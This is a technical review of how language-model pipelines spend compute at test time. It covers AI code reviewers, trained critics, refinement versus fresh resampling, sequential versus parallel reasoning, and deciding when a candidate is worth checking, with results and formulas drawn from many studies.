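By late 2025, OpenAI was using a trained reviewer on every code change in its own repositories. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a rule for deciding what it should report. Let p be the probability that a finding is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost for a person to verify it, and F the further damage from a false alarm. The finding is worth showing if

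pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0,

which is the same as

p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, a finding takes 5 minutes to verify, and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage. The threshold is then 15/70, or 21%. In the table above, the third critique's new findings meet this threshold but the fourth's do not, so the developer should stop at three. If the bug would take eight hours to fix, the threshold falls to 3% and nine critiques are worthwhile.

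Verification can take much longer than five minutes. In a 2025 talk with the same title, Trębacz said he had dismissed several of the reviewer's comments as wrong and found out only after an hour's work that they were right. If verification takes an hour, the threshold for the eight-hour bug rises from 3% to 14%, and only four critiques are worth sampling.

The simplest way to trade precision against recall is to change the prompt. GPT-5 had high recall and low precision when told to list every possible issue, and the reverse when told to report only serious and certain bugs. Trębacz and colleagues chose high precision for the deployed reviewer because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They chose high recall for checks that feed into training, where no person reads the false alarms.

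GPT-5 caught more serious issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Special training improved it further. In actual use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had written on its own. The author edited the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. An edit is only a rough sign that the comment was correct, but it shows that someone thought the comment worth acting on.

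Trębacz and colleagues also varied the reviewer's compute and measured its recall on bugs that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used. More compute mostly reduced false alarms. On small budgets, recall fell faster for code written by Codex than for code written by people, possibly because the same model writes and reviews it. The test could not credit the reviewer for real bugs that nobody had found before, so it may understate the value of a larger budget. Trębacz and colleagues reported the reviewer's compute but did not compare the reviewer with a verifier that returns only a score.

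### When a plain score does as well or better

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues tested this by sampling two answers and choosing between them in two ways. One used a score, the model's probability that each answer had a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged how serious the reported flaw was. For summaries, choosing by score gave better answers, and the gap did not shrink as the models grew. One possible reason is that the score can reflect clues that make poor critiques, such as the style of a labeler whose summaries tend to be weak.

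The score also did better on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and on multiple-choice reading questions. On these tasks a program checked whether each critique was valid, so a wrong guess by the critic did no harm. Critiques have this advantage whenever checking a reported flaw is much easier than finding one.

McAleese and colleagues found that scores and critiques can also miss different bugs. They trained a classifier to tell altered code from unaltered code. In the 10% of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, the critic caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. This doesn't show that the critic was better overall, since they selected the classifier's worst cases, but it suggests using both.

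Some of the apparent value of a critique may come from its verdict. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique found a flaw serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. But the 24% covers only the answers that the critic singled out. A score that flagged suspicious answers might have produced part of that increase without a written critique.

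In another of their experiments, critiques did not significantly help contractors choose between two programs for a hard competition problem, one correct and one wrong. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect an imbalance in compute. They had sampled the generator many times to obtain pairs that were hard to tell apart, but sampled only one critique of each program, and the critic could not spot the remaining bugs. This was an early critic without the 28-sample search, so the experiment doesn't show how much a larger critique budget would have helped.

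A broader comparison is JETTS, a benchmark from the software company Salesforce. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten judge models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on answers from eight generators in mathematics, programming and instruction following. For each task, a judge picked the best of ten responses. They scored the choice as

h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy),

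where p_greedy is the accuracy of the generator's default answer and p_oracle that of a perfect choice among the ten.

The best judge scored 0.177 and the best reward model 0.113, while every judge with fewer than 70 billion parameters scored below 0.04. On the two mathematics sets where voting was possible, no judge reliably beat majority voting. Writing critiques made no obvious difference to how well judges selected answers. The top judge, Skywork-Critic 70B, only compares answers, and it scored about the same as SFR-Judge 70B, which can also write critiques. This is weak evidence because the two also differ in their training.

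Zhou and colleagues then gave the critiques to the generator, which could revise its first answer up to nine times, and the judge picked the best version. The researchers compared this version with the default answer and with the judge's pick from ten separately sampled responses, and took the lower ratio. None of the six judges that write critiques produced a net gain, with average ratios from 0.94 to just under 1. The researchers read over 100 of the revisions and found that judges often praised wrong answers for being easy to follow and criticised correct ones for minor style issues. Revising in response to such critiques can leave errors in place and spoil correct answers.

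JETTS gives each method the same number of responses but does not count the judge's compute. Comparing every pair of ten responses takes at least 45 calls to the judge, while a reward model needs ten short passes. Counting that compute would make the judges look worse.

### Critiques of critiques

It may be easy to check a claim that step 7 of a long proof divides by zero, even if checking the whole proof is hard. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, asked whether judging a critique is also easier than writing one. In their procedure, a critic reads two answers to a question, compares them and gives its own answer. A second-level critic does the same after reading the two answers and two critiques of them.

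They counted every answer and critique as one unit of effort, so a second-level critique takes five: two answers, two critiques and the final judgment. They compared it with a vote that used the same number of units. The table shows accuracy in percent when people with bachelor's degrees did all the work. Each test had 64 multiple-choice questions.

| Test | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | One second-level critique |
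|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| School mathematics | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

The way effort is counted is reasonable for people. In mathematics, a second-level critique took a recorded total of 74 minutes, and five answers took 73. In Chinese reading, the critique took 74 minutes and five answers took 89. Most of the gain comes from the first round of critiques. The second level improves on a vote among critiques by at most four percentage points, or fewer than three questions, so the evidence that critiquing keeps getting easier is weak.

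Wen and colleagues also had people judge AI answers with and without AI critiques, which comes close to measuring the value defined above. With critiques from Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, the judges' accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.3% in mathematics but fell from 67.2% to 64.1% in English, and they took slightly less time in both subjects. With critiques from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.3% in mathematics and from 59.4% to 67.2% in English, and judges took up to a minute longer. The critiques again added little human time, but their benefit was inconsistent. This comparison did not count the model's compute.

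When models did all the work, critiques mostly failed to improve on the first answers. When Qwen2.5-14B was given one correct and one wrong answer to a difficult question, it gave the correct one 55.5% of the time, barely above chance. With two more levels of critique, the figure was 52.3%. When both answers were wrong, it almost never found the right one. A critic that mostly repeats what it has read adds little to a vote. Counting units also favours the higher levels when models do the work, because a third-level critic has to read six earlier texts before it writes anything.

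### Training critics on what their critiques achieve

More recent critics learn from whether their critiques lead to correct answers. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) began with the usual method of training a model on example critiques with correct verdicts. On AIME 2025 problems, this raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-14B critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the generator used the critiques to revise its solutions, its accuracy was 15.0%, compared with 14.5% using the untrained model's critiques and 14.4% with no critique. The trained critic often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, and it tended to locate errors without explaining how to fix them.

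They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_verdict + λR_revision.

R_verdict is 1 if the critic judges the solution correctly and 0 otherwise. R_revision applies only when the critic correctly judges a solution to be wrong. The generator then writes eight revisions, and R_revision is the share that are correct. Since the revisions take a lot of compute, the researchers trained for 600 steps with λ = 0 and then for 300 with λ = 1. Accuracy after one revision rose to 18.5% in the first stage and 21.2% in the second. A run that kept λ = 0 in the second stage reached 19.6%, so rewarding useful advice accounts for about 1.6 points of the final figure and better verdicts for most of the rest.

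Tang and colleagues also used the critic as a filter, discarding solutions it judged wrong before taking a majority vote. They compared methods at equal numbers of solutions and did not count the compute used by the critiques, which grew during training to an average of 3,500 tokens for one version of the critic and 8,000 for the other. Their figures allow a rough correction. With a stronger generator, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a plain vote among 64 solutions to AIME 2025 problems was right 62.0% of the time, while a filtered vote among only eight was right 65.2% of the time. Eight solutions with one critique each take less compute than 64 solutions unless a critique takes at least seven times as much as a solution. The filter uses only the critic's verdict, so the gain comes from reasoning before scoring and does not require anyone to read the critique.

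Sampling 64 critiques for each question and combining their verdicts raised the critic's accuracy by up to 4% on AIME 2025, but by very little on a set of olympiad problems. At the lengths above, 64 critiques total 224,000 to 512,000 tokens, and the researchers again left these tokens out of the comparison. A developer would probably gain more from a few critiques of several solutions.

*Critique-RL* explains why rewarding a critic only for good revisions is not enough. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tried two such rewards. Rewarding correct final answers made the critic too cautious, so it left many wrong answers alone, while favouring the correction of wrong answers made it so aggressive that it led the generator to change correct ones. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on one type of answer, correct or wrong, and worsened them on the other. They therefore trained the critic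 on verdicts first, then added the revision reward in a second stage while still rewarding correct verdicts.

With Qwen2.5-7B as both generator and critic, accuracy on MATH was 45.7% without a critic, 51.8% with a critic trained only on examples, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The best of three other training methods, two of which also used reinforcement learning, reached 54.1%. Verdict accuracy was 67.6% for the example-trained critic and 85.2% for the two-stage critic. Results improved with every critic when the researchers supplied correct verdicts from the answer key, so wrong verdicts were part of the reason the weaker critics did worse.

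Xi and colleagues report that their critic has about twice the sampling efficiency of the one trained on examples, so the generator needs about half as many revisions for at least one to be correct. The figure measures coverage per sample, not per token.

They also compared critiques with voting, counting each critique and each revision as one answer. One round of answer, critique and revision was right 58.4% of the time, while a vote among three answers from a generator trained directly by reinforcement learning was right 52.4% of the time. A critique may be longer than an answer, so the two methods may not have used equal compute. But even a vote among 12 answers was right only 56.8% of the time, so the critique and revision would together have to use more compute than 11 answers before voting could be the better choice. This comparison leaves out the compute for training. A revision is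 also a second attempt at the problem, which might have succeeded without the critique.

The gains were smaller with a stronger generator. With feedback from the 7-billion-parameter critic, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 79.1% to 80.3%, about six more problems out of 500.

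## When does refining an answer beat drawing a new one?

A revision is also a second attempt, so it may improve on the first answer even if seeing that answer and its critique doesn't help. Testing whether seeing them helps requires comparing revisions with new answers generated without either.

### One round of checking and revising

Suppose the first answer is correct with probability p, and the pipeline revises it only if a check flags it. Let d_c be the chance that the check flags a correct answer and d_w the chance that it flags a wrong one. Revision breaks a flagged correct answer with probability b and fixes a flagged wrong one with probability r. Accuracy after one round is then

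p(1 − d_c b) + (1 − p) d_w r.

The first term covers correct answers that stay correct, and the second covers wrong answers that the pipeline catches and fixes. With p = 0.5, d_c = 0.1, d_w = 0.7, b = 0.5 and r = 0.3, accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.58, because the pipeline fixes 10.5% of all answers and breaks 2.5%. If the pipeline skipped the check and revised every answer, d_c and d_w would both be 1 and accuracy would fall to 0.40.

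Suppose the pipeline uses the same check but replaces each flagged answer with a new one that is correct half the time. Both b and r are then 0.5, and accuracy is 0.65, compared with 0.58 from refinement.

This comparison is unfair to refinement, because the problems that a model gets wrong are usually harder than average. Suppose the model solves half the problems on 90% of attempts and the other half on 10%, so p is still 0.5. Nine in ten wrong first answers then come from the hard half. A fresh draw succeeds only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time after a wrong answer, and 82% of the time after a correct one. With r = 0.18 and b = 0.18, resampling gives 0.55, so refinement, at 0.58, now does better. A developer should therefore compare refinement with fresh draws on the same flagged problems, because the model's average success rate is too high a standard.

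### Revising without outside feedback

When a model checks its own work, d_w can be very low. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested two refinement methods on math problems with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. In Reflexion, the model reflects and tries again only if it judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so d_w was zero and Reflexion never revised anything. Mirzaei therefore added a version that always retries.

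On 150 MATH-500 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 66.7% of the time with one solution of about 540 tokens. Self-Refine used about 2,600 tokens and had the same accuracy. Forced retries used 3,200 tokens and lowered accuracy to 63.3%. Majority voting reached 73.0% with about 2,600 tokens and 73.5% with 3,200. Mirzaei did not count the tokens the model read, which favours refinement.

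*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) counts every operation, including reading. The method starts with four solutions and prompts the model to correct each one, or to copy it word for word if it needs no correction. The revisions involve no random sampling, so a model that copies a solution once would copy it every time. The method therefore stops revising that solution and draws a new one. When the budget runs out, it takes a majority vote.

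About half of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first revisions changed nothing. Revising the original four solutions added at most 2.5 percentage points, while the new solutions added 3 to 6. At equal compute, the whole method matched majority voting on three of five sets of competition problems and did worse on the other two, by up to 7.3 points. But it was faster on a subset of MATH-500, taking a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for majority voting at the same accuracy. This was partly because the model can check copied text in parallel instead of writing it token by token.

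Bilal and colleagues also measured net repair, the share of revisions that turn a wrong answer into a correct one minus the share that do the opposite. Across models and benchmarks, net repair had a correlation of 0.76 with the method's lead over majority voting. When net repair was above 0.25%, the method was 1.3 points ahead on average, and when it was negative, the method was 8.7 points behind. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) similarly splits the change in accuracy after each round into a recovery rate and a regression rate. In both cases, the two quantities are versions of the terms (1 − p)d_w r and p d_c b in the formula.

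Revision can beat majority voting without improving the reasoning. In two tests with Google's Gemma 4, only 37% to 41% of the first solutions put the final answer in the required box, compared with 98% to 100% after revision. This made the revision method 7 to 14.5 points better than majority voting, but a developer could probably get much of that gain by fixing the prompt or the code that reads the answers.

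Better feedback can increase the number of answers that refinement fixes relative to the number it breaks. According to *PRISM* (2026), most refinement methods fix only slightly more answers than they break on GPQA Diamond, but guiding revisions with a verifier that scores each step makes the difference much larger.

### When tests flag the failures

In programming, a developer can often run unit tests to decide which answers to revise. If the tests also define success, d_c is 0 and d_w is 1, so revision can't reduce accuracy. The formula becomes p + (1 − p)r, and refinement beats resampling whenever r is higher than the success rate of a fresh draw on the failed problems.

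*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with writing new ones, using the models of the time. When a program failed its tests, the model received the error message, explained the fault and wrote a repaired version. With GPT-4 on APPS, a set of programming problems, ten first drafts and one repair of each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs. Two first drafts and ten repairs of each solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh programs. Having more first drafts made the model more likely to have one close enough to correct to repair.

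These comparisons count programs but not explanations, though Olausson and colleagues found the same overall trends when they counted every token written. They also found that stronger models repaired more programs on easier tasks, but fresh programs were more likely to succeed on those tasks too, so a high r doesn't show that refinement is better. Critiques were one weak point, since explanations from human programmers raised GPT-4's repair success from 33.3% to 52.6%.

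*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) used an experiment designed like a drug trial to separate the effects of the extra attempt, the failed program and the test output. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. The retries differed only in what Verma added to the original prompt. The placebo was the failed program with a notice that it was incorrect, but no explanation of why. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

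| Added to the prompt on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and notice (placebo) | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Test output seems to help the smallest model by 12.2 points compared with no retries, but the model scores 6.1 points lower with it than with blind resampling. Test output and the placebo did not differ statistically significantly at any model size, and at 7 billion parameters neither differed significantly from blind resampling. Blind resampling also used the fewest output tokens, about half as many as retries with test output for the smallest model and about 10% fewer for the other two.

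Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, a model's tendency to stay close to an attempt it has just read. When the models saw their failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Adding two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt made no significant difference, so prompt length alone did not explain the loss. Asking the models to diagnose the failure before retrying reduced anchoring, but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as blind resampling.

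Anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is better. Verma repeated the experiment with two DeepSeek-Coder models and an uncompressed version of the smallest Qwen model. The weakest of the six configurations solved 20% of tasks on its first attempt and lost 13.8 points under the placebo, while the strongest solved 71% and lost 1.9. The correlation between first-attempt accuracy and the loss was 0.96. Weaker models lose more partly because they have more failed tasks on which a loss can occur. As a share of failed tasks, the loss still tends to shrink as accuracy rises, but less regularly than the correlation suggests. It was 14% to 18% for the four weaker configurations, 11% for the second strongest and 7% for the strongest.

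### Repair with stronger models

Refinement looks better in results for larger models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared up to five attempts with error messages against five independent attempts on the 164 HumanEval problems.

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with resampling | Tokens, repair | Tokens, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
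| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens and becomes more competitive as models improve. The first conclusion depends on when each method stops. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, but the resampling totals appear to include all five draws for every problem. For the 70-billion-parameter model, those totals imply about 280 tokens per draw. The model failed 28 of the 164 problems on its first attempt. If its first draws in resampling succeed equally often, resampling with the same stopping rule would need at most 164 + 4 × 28 = 276 draws, or about 78,000 tokens, which is 30% less than repair used. The same calculation favours resampling for all four models, because a repair prompt includes the failed program and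 the error message.

This affects the accuracy results less, but the leads for Scout and the 70-billion-parameter model are only six and four problems. Arimbur also acknowledges as a confound that repair always took the most likely next token, while resampling used random sampling.

In the experiment, r varied with both the model and the type of error. Over four rounds, Llama 3.1 8B repaired 30% of the programs that failed at first, and Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 73%. Across all the models, repair succeeded for about 77% of undefined-name errors but only 45% of errors where the program ran and gave the wrong output. An undefined-name error identifies the faulty name, but when the output is wrong, the model usually has to work out which part of the logic failed. Two rounds of repair raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 6.7 points, or by 12.2 points when it was asked to reason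 through the error before fixing it, although its first-attempt accuracy also varied by up to 3 points between those runs.

### Sequential and parallel sampling in reasoning models

Researchers of reasoning models often compare sequential sampling, in which each new solution follows the earlier ones, with parallel sampling, in which the model draws each one independently. Two groups that made this comparison reached opposite conclusions.

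Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on AIME and GPQA Diamond problems. In the sequential version, they prompted the model to continue its analysis and look for gaps or errors. In the parallel version, the model wrote separate solutions and the researchers took a vote on the answer. Each version used three, six or nine steps or solutions, of up to 4,096 tokens each. The sequential version won in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential steps and 30.0% with six parallel solutions.

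The token limit could explain much of this gap. A parallel solution has to stop at 4,096 tokens even if it has no answer yet, while a sequential solution can continue the same reasoning in the next step. Sequential solutions may therefore benefit mainly from having more room to finish. With six steps, the sequential lead ranged from 7 to 47 points on AIME 2025, but it was 3 points or less for four of the five models on GPQA Diamond.

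The results also contain an inconsistency. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024 with six steps, one table gives the sequential version 66.7%, but another gives at most 56.7% for any way of combining the steps, a difference of three problems. At the lower figure, the sequential version would only tie with the parallel one.

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) set no limit on thinking for Gemini 2.5 models and a limit of 32,000 tokens for Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. Parallel sampling did better than sequential sampling on both AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The researchers then tested three possible reasons for the gap.

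Parallel sampling ends with a vote or a selection among several solutions, which might explain part of its advantage over sequential sampling. Applying the same selection to sequential solutions narrowed the gap on programming problems but did not close it. With a perfect selector, the gap persisted or grew, so sequential sampling had lower coverage, meaning it produced at least one correct solution for fewer problems.

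Longer prompts might also distract the model. To test this, Gu and colleagues put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before each programming problem. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. It was 62.2% with no added code and 63.2% with the most.

The evidence was stronger for the remaining explanation, that the model explores less after reading its earlier solutions. Sequential solutions were more alike in every comparison. After several rounds in which it could see the full history, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer than 2,000 tokens of reasoning on average. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave nearly the same faulty argument and the same wrong answer (147 instead of 735) in its seventh and eighth solutions. This resembles the anchoring that Verma found in much smaller models. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls such repeated answers "attractors" and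 argues that they are common to sequential methods.

Gu and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of solutions. The sequential version probably used fewer tokens, because its later solutions involved less thinking, so an equal token budget would have allowed it more rounds. But more rounds would have done little for Gemini 2.5 Flash on programming problems with its full history in context, because accuracy stayed flat as rounds were added.

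When the sequential version received errors from every test used for grading, including the hidden ones, it caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. A deployed system would rarely have such complete tests. With errors from only the public tests, the sequential version remained behind, partly because a program that passes those tests gets no further feedback even if it is wrong.

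### A pipeline trained to check and revise

The clearest result in favour of refinement comes from a model trained for it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, built a pipeline for competitive programming at ByteDance Seed, the Chinese company's AI research group. Programs are hard to put to a majority vote, since two correct ones can look completely different, so the model judges its own work. The pipeline runs as follows:

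1. It starts up to 16 independent threads, and the model writes a solution in each.
2. The model checks each solution eight times, writing out its reasoning and a verdict each time.
3. If all eight verdicts are positive, the thread stops.
4. Otherwise, the pipeline picks one negative verdict at random, and the model writes a new solution with the old one and that verdict's reasoning in view. Each thread can go through up to 16 rounds of writing and checking.
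5. When every thread has finished, the pipeline ranks all solutions from all rounds by their number of positive verdicts and returns the top one. If there is a tie, it prefers the solution from the earlier round.

The last step protects correct solutions. In the formula above, a revision that breaks a correct answer always lowers accuracy. Here the original stays in the pool, so a bad revision lowers accuracy only if it gets more positive verdicts than the original. This protection is important because, if each verdict independently accepts a correct solution 96% of the time, requiring unanimity flags 28% of correct solutions here.

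The 96% figure comes from Zhang and colleagues' verifier training experiment. Starting from a 36-billion-parameter model, they used reinforcement learning on about 160,000 candidate programs that unit tests had marked correct or incorrect, and rewarded the model for each correct verdict. The model accepted about 96% of correct programs both before and after this training. The share of accepted programs that were correct rose from about 78% to 89%, so the training mainly taught the model to catch wrong programs, which raises d_w. The verifier training also helped the model write programs. After further training on writing solutions, its accuracy reached about 38%, compared with a plateau of about 33% without the verifier training, at a similar number of tokens per solution.

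For the main experiments, the verifier was trained further on the full sequence of writing, checking and revising, then tested on 456 hard problems. The figures are approximate.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 60,000 | 34% |
| Parallel solutions, ranked by verdicts | 160,000 | 45% |
| One thread with refinement | 160,000 | 49% |
| One thread with refinement | 500,000 | 55% |
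| 16 threads with refinement | 7.6 million | 61% |

Refinement did better than parallel solutions at every token budget tested, but a single thread of refinement stopped improving at about 55% accuracy. Adding threads raised accuracy by another 6 points and took about 15 times as many tokens.

Some of refinement's four-point lead at 160,000 tokens may come from stopping early rather than from revising answers. Refinement stops working on a problem once a solution passes all its checks, so it spends most of its tokens on problems that still look unsolved. The parallel version draws the same number of solutions for easy and hard problems. A fairer test would keep the same checks and stopping rule, but have the model discard each rejected solution and start again without seeing it. Zhang and colleagues do not report that test.

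Second, it is unclear whether the token totals include the verdicts. Verdicts averaged about 10,000 tokens after the first stage of training. At that length, two solutions with eight verdicts each would take about 280,000 tokens, yet parallel sampling reached 45% at 160,000. Either the totals leave out the verdicts or the final model wrote much shorter ones. This matters more for a comparison with a method that does no checking than for the comparison between refinement and parallel solutions, which both use eight verdicts per solution.

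Training on the full pipeline made little difference to the final result. At the largest budget, the model trained this way reached 61%, while a model trained separately on checking and writing reached about 60% after starting 4 points higher with one solution. Better checking might have helped more. In an earlier version without refinement, using eight verdicts instead of one raised accuracy with eight threads from 43% to 48%, still below the 54% coverage.

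### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the outcome.

| Study | Models | Feedback | Alternative to refinement | Matched by | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olausson and colleagues | GPT-4 on APPS | Test errors, explained by the model | Fresh programs | Number of programs | Refinement, with many first drafts |
| Verma | Code models, 1.5B to 7B | Test output | Fresh programs after each failure | Number of retries | Resampling below 7B, tie at 7B |
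| Arimbur | 8B to 70B | Error messages | Five fresh programs per problem | Number of attempts | Refinement for two of four models |
| Mirzaei | 1.5B to 7B | The model's own critique | Majority vote | Tokens written | Resampling |
| Bilal and colleagues | Mostly 7B to 9B | None | Majority vote | All operations | Tie or resampling in most cases |
| Sharma and Chopra | Large open models | A prompt to look for errors | Majority vote | Token limit | Refinement |
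| Gu and colleagues | 7B to Gemini 2.5 | A prompt to answer again, or test errors | Majority vote or best-of-n | Number of solutions | Resampling |
| Zhang and colleagues | 36B, trained to check and revise | The model's own verdicts | Best-of-n with the same checks | Tokens | Refinement |

Differences in how the two studies matched compute probably explain much of their disagreement over reasoning models. The token limit in one may have held back parallel sampling, and matching by number of solutions in the other may have held back sequential sampling. An experiment that gave every solution enough tokens to finish and compared total operations would avoid both problems.

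Better feedback also helps, but only if the model can use it. Complete test errors closed the gap for two of the three models that Gu and colleagues tested, and the ByteDance model had a verifier trained to find faults. In Verma's experiment, however, small models did no better with real test output than with a placebo. This suggests that a developer should check that detailed feedback raises r above what a simple notice of failure achieves before budgeting compute for it.

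Resampling, the alternative to refinement, is also stronger in some subjects than in others. In mathematics, it can use a majority vote instead of a verifier. Programs usually need a verifier or tests with either method, so resampling loses that advantage. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) likewise argues that the right choice probably differs across tasks.

Refinement and resampling also work well together, because most of the gain from revision tends to come early. In Arimbur's experiments, the first two rounds of repair produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. Bilal and colleagues gained more from replacing finished solutions than from revising them, and the ByteDance pipeline needed new threads to get past 55%. For a capable model with informative feedback, a reasonable starting point is therefore to draw several first attempts, revise each rejected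 one once or twice, and use the rest of the budget for new attempts. For a small model, or one with no feedback beyond its own untrained judgment, the evidence favours drawing new attempts from the start.

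## How should the split adapt to each task?

Giving every task the same number of attempts, revisions and checks uses too much compute on easy tasks and too little on hard ones. Suppose a pipeline has an exact checker and 32 attempts to divide between two problems. The model solves the first on 50% of attempts and the second on 2%. With 16 attempts each, the pipeline almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 28% chance of solving the second, so it solves 1.28 problems on average. Moving ten attempts from the first problem to the second lowers the chance of solving the first to 98% but raises the chance of solving the second to 41%, so the average rises to 1.39.

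A developer rarely knows these solve rates in advance. Adaptive methods differ mainly in how they identify hard tasks, how much compute that takes, and whether they ever stop before solving a task.

### Changing the method with difficulty

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave every problem the same number of samples but varied how the model used them. They sorted 500 MATH problems into five equal groups by how often PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, solved them. For each group and budget, they picked the method that worked best on half of the problems and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

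One set of experiments compared best-of-n with beam search guided by a process reward model, on problems grouped by difficulty. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew, probably because it exploited errors in the reward model. On the next two groups it consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest group no method made much progress. Choosing the method by group nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-n while using a quarter of the samples, for example 16 instead of 64.

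In another set of experiments, they trained the model to revise its answers and divided the samples between chains of revisions and independent first attempts. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, because the first attempt was often nearly right. Harder problems often needed a mix of the two, because a poor first approach may need replacing. The revision model turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones at the next step, so the pipeline chose an answer from the whole chain instead of returning the last one. Matching the mix to each problem's difficulty beat best-of-n with as few as a quarter of the samples.

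Neither saving counts the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty. When the estimate came from a learned verifier instead of the answer key, some of the benefit for search also faded at larger budgets. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best method depends heavily on the generator and the process reward model as well as on difficulty, so a developer can't reuse one pipeline's list of best methods in another.

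### When is a candidate worth checking?

Many pipelines have both a score that takes little compute and an exact check that takes much more. For example, a reward model can score a program in a fraction of a second, while a full test suite takes much longer. For each candidate, the pipeline must either run the check or draw another candidate. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) derives the best rule for this choice when the pipeline keeps going until a candidate passes.

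Let c_gen be the cost of generating and scoring a candidate, c_ver the cost of a check, and h the chance that a candidate with a given score passes. Let J be the expected total cost of the best policy from a fresh start. If the pipeline discards a candidate, it is back at the start and expects to pay J. If it checks the candidate, it expects to pay

c_ver + (1 − h)J.

Checking is better when hJ is greater than c_ver, which means when h exceeds the threshold

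τ* = c_ver / J.

A candidate above the threshold saves hJ − c_ver on average, and one below it saves nothing. The expected cost from a fresh start is therefore

J = c_gen + J − E[max(hJ − c_ver, 0)],

where E is the average over candidates. The two J terms cancel, so the cost of generating a candidate equals its average saving. Replacing J with c_ver/τ* gives

c_ver × E[max(h − τ*, 0)] = τ* × c_gen.

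This equation has exactly one solution, and the expected cost of solving the problem is c_ver/τ*.

Suppose generating a candidate takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. A fifth of candidates score high and pass half the time, while the rest pass 5% of the time. If the threshold lies between 5% and 50%, the equation becomes 10 × 0.2 × (0.5 − τ*) = τ*, so τ* = 1/3 and the pipeline should check only the high scorers. This takes an expected 30 units per passing candidate. Checking everything takes 11 units per candidate, and 14% of candidates pass, so the expected total is about 79 units per passing candidate. The two policies are equally good when a check takes about 0.56 units, and checking everything is better when a check takes less.

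The threshold also depends on the problem. On a harder problem where both pass rates are a tenth as high, τ* falls to 1/30 and the expected compute rises to 300. A candidate with a 5% chance of passing is then worth checking, though it wasn't on the first problem.

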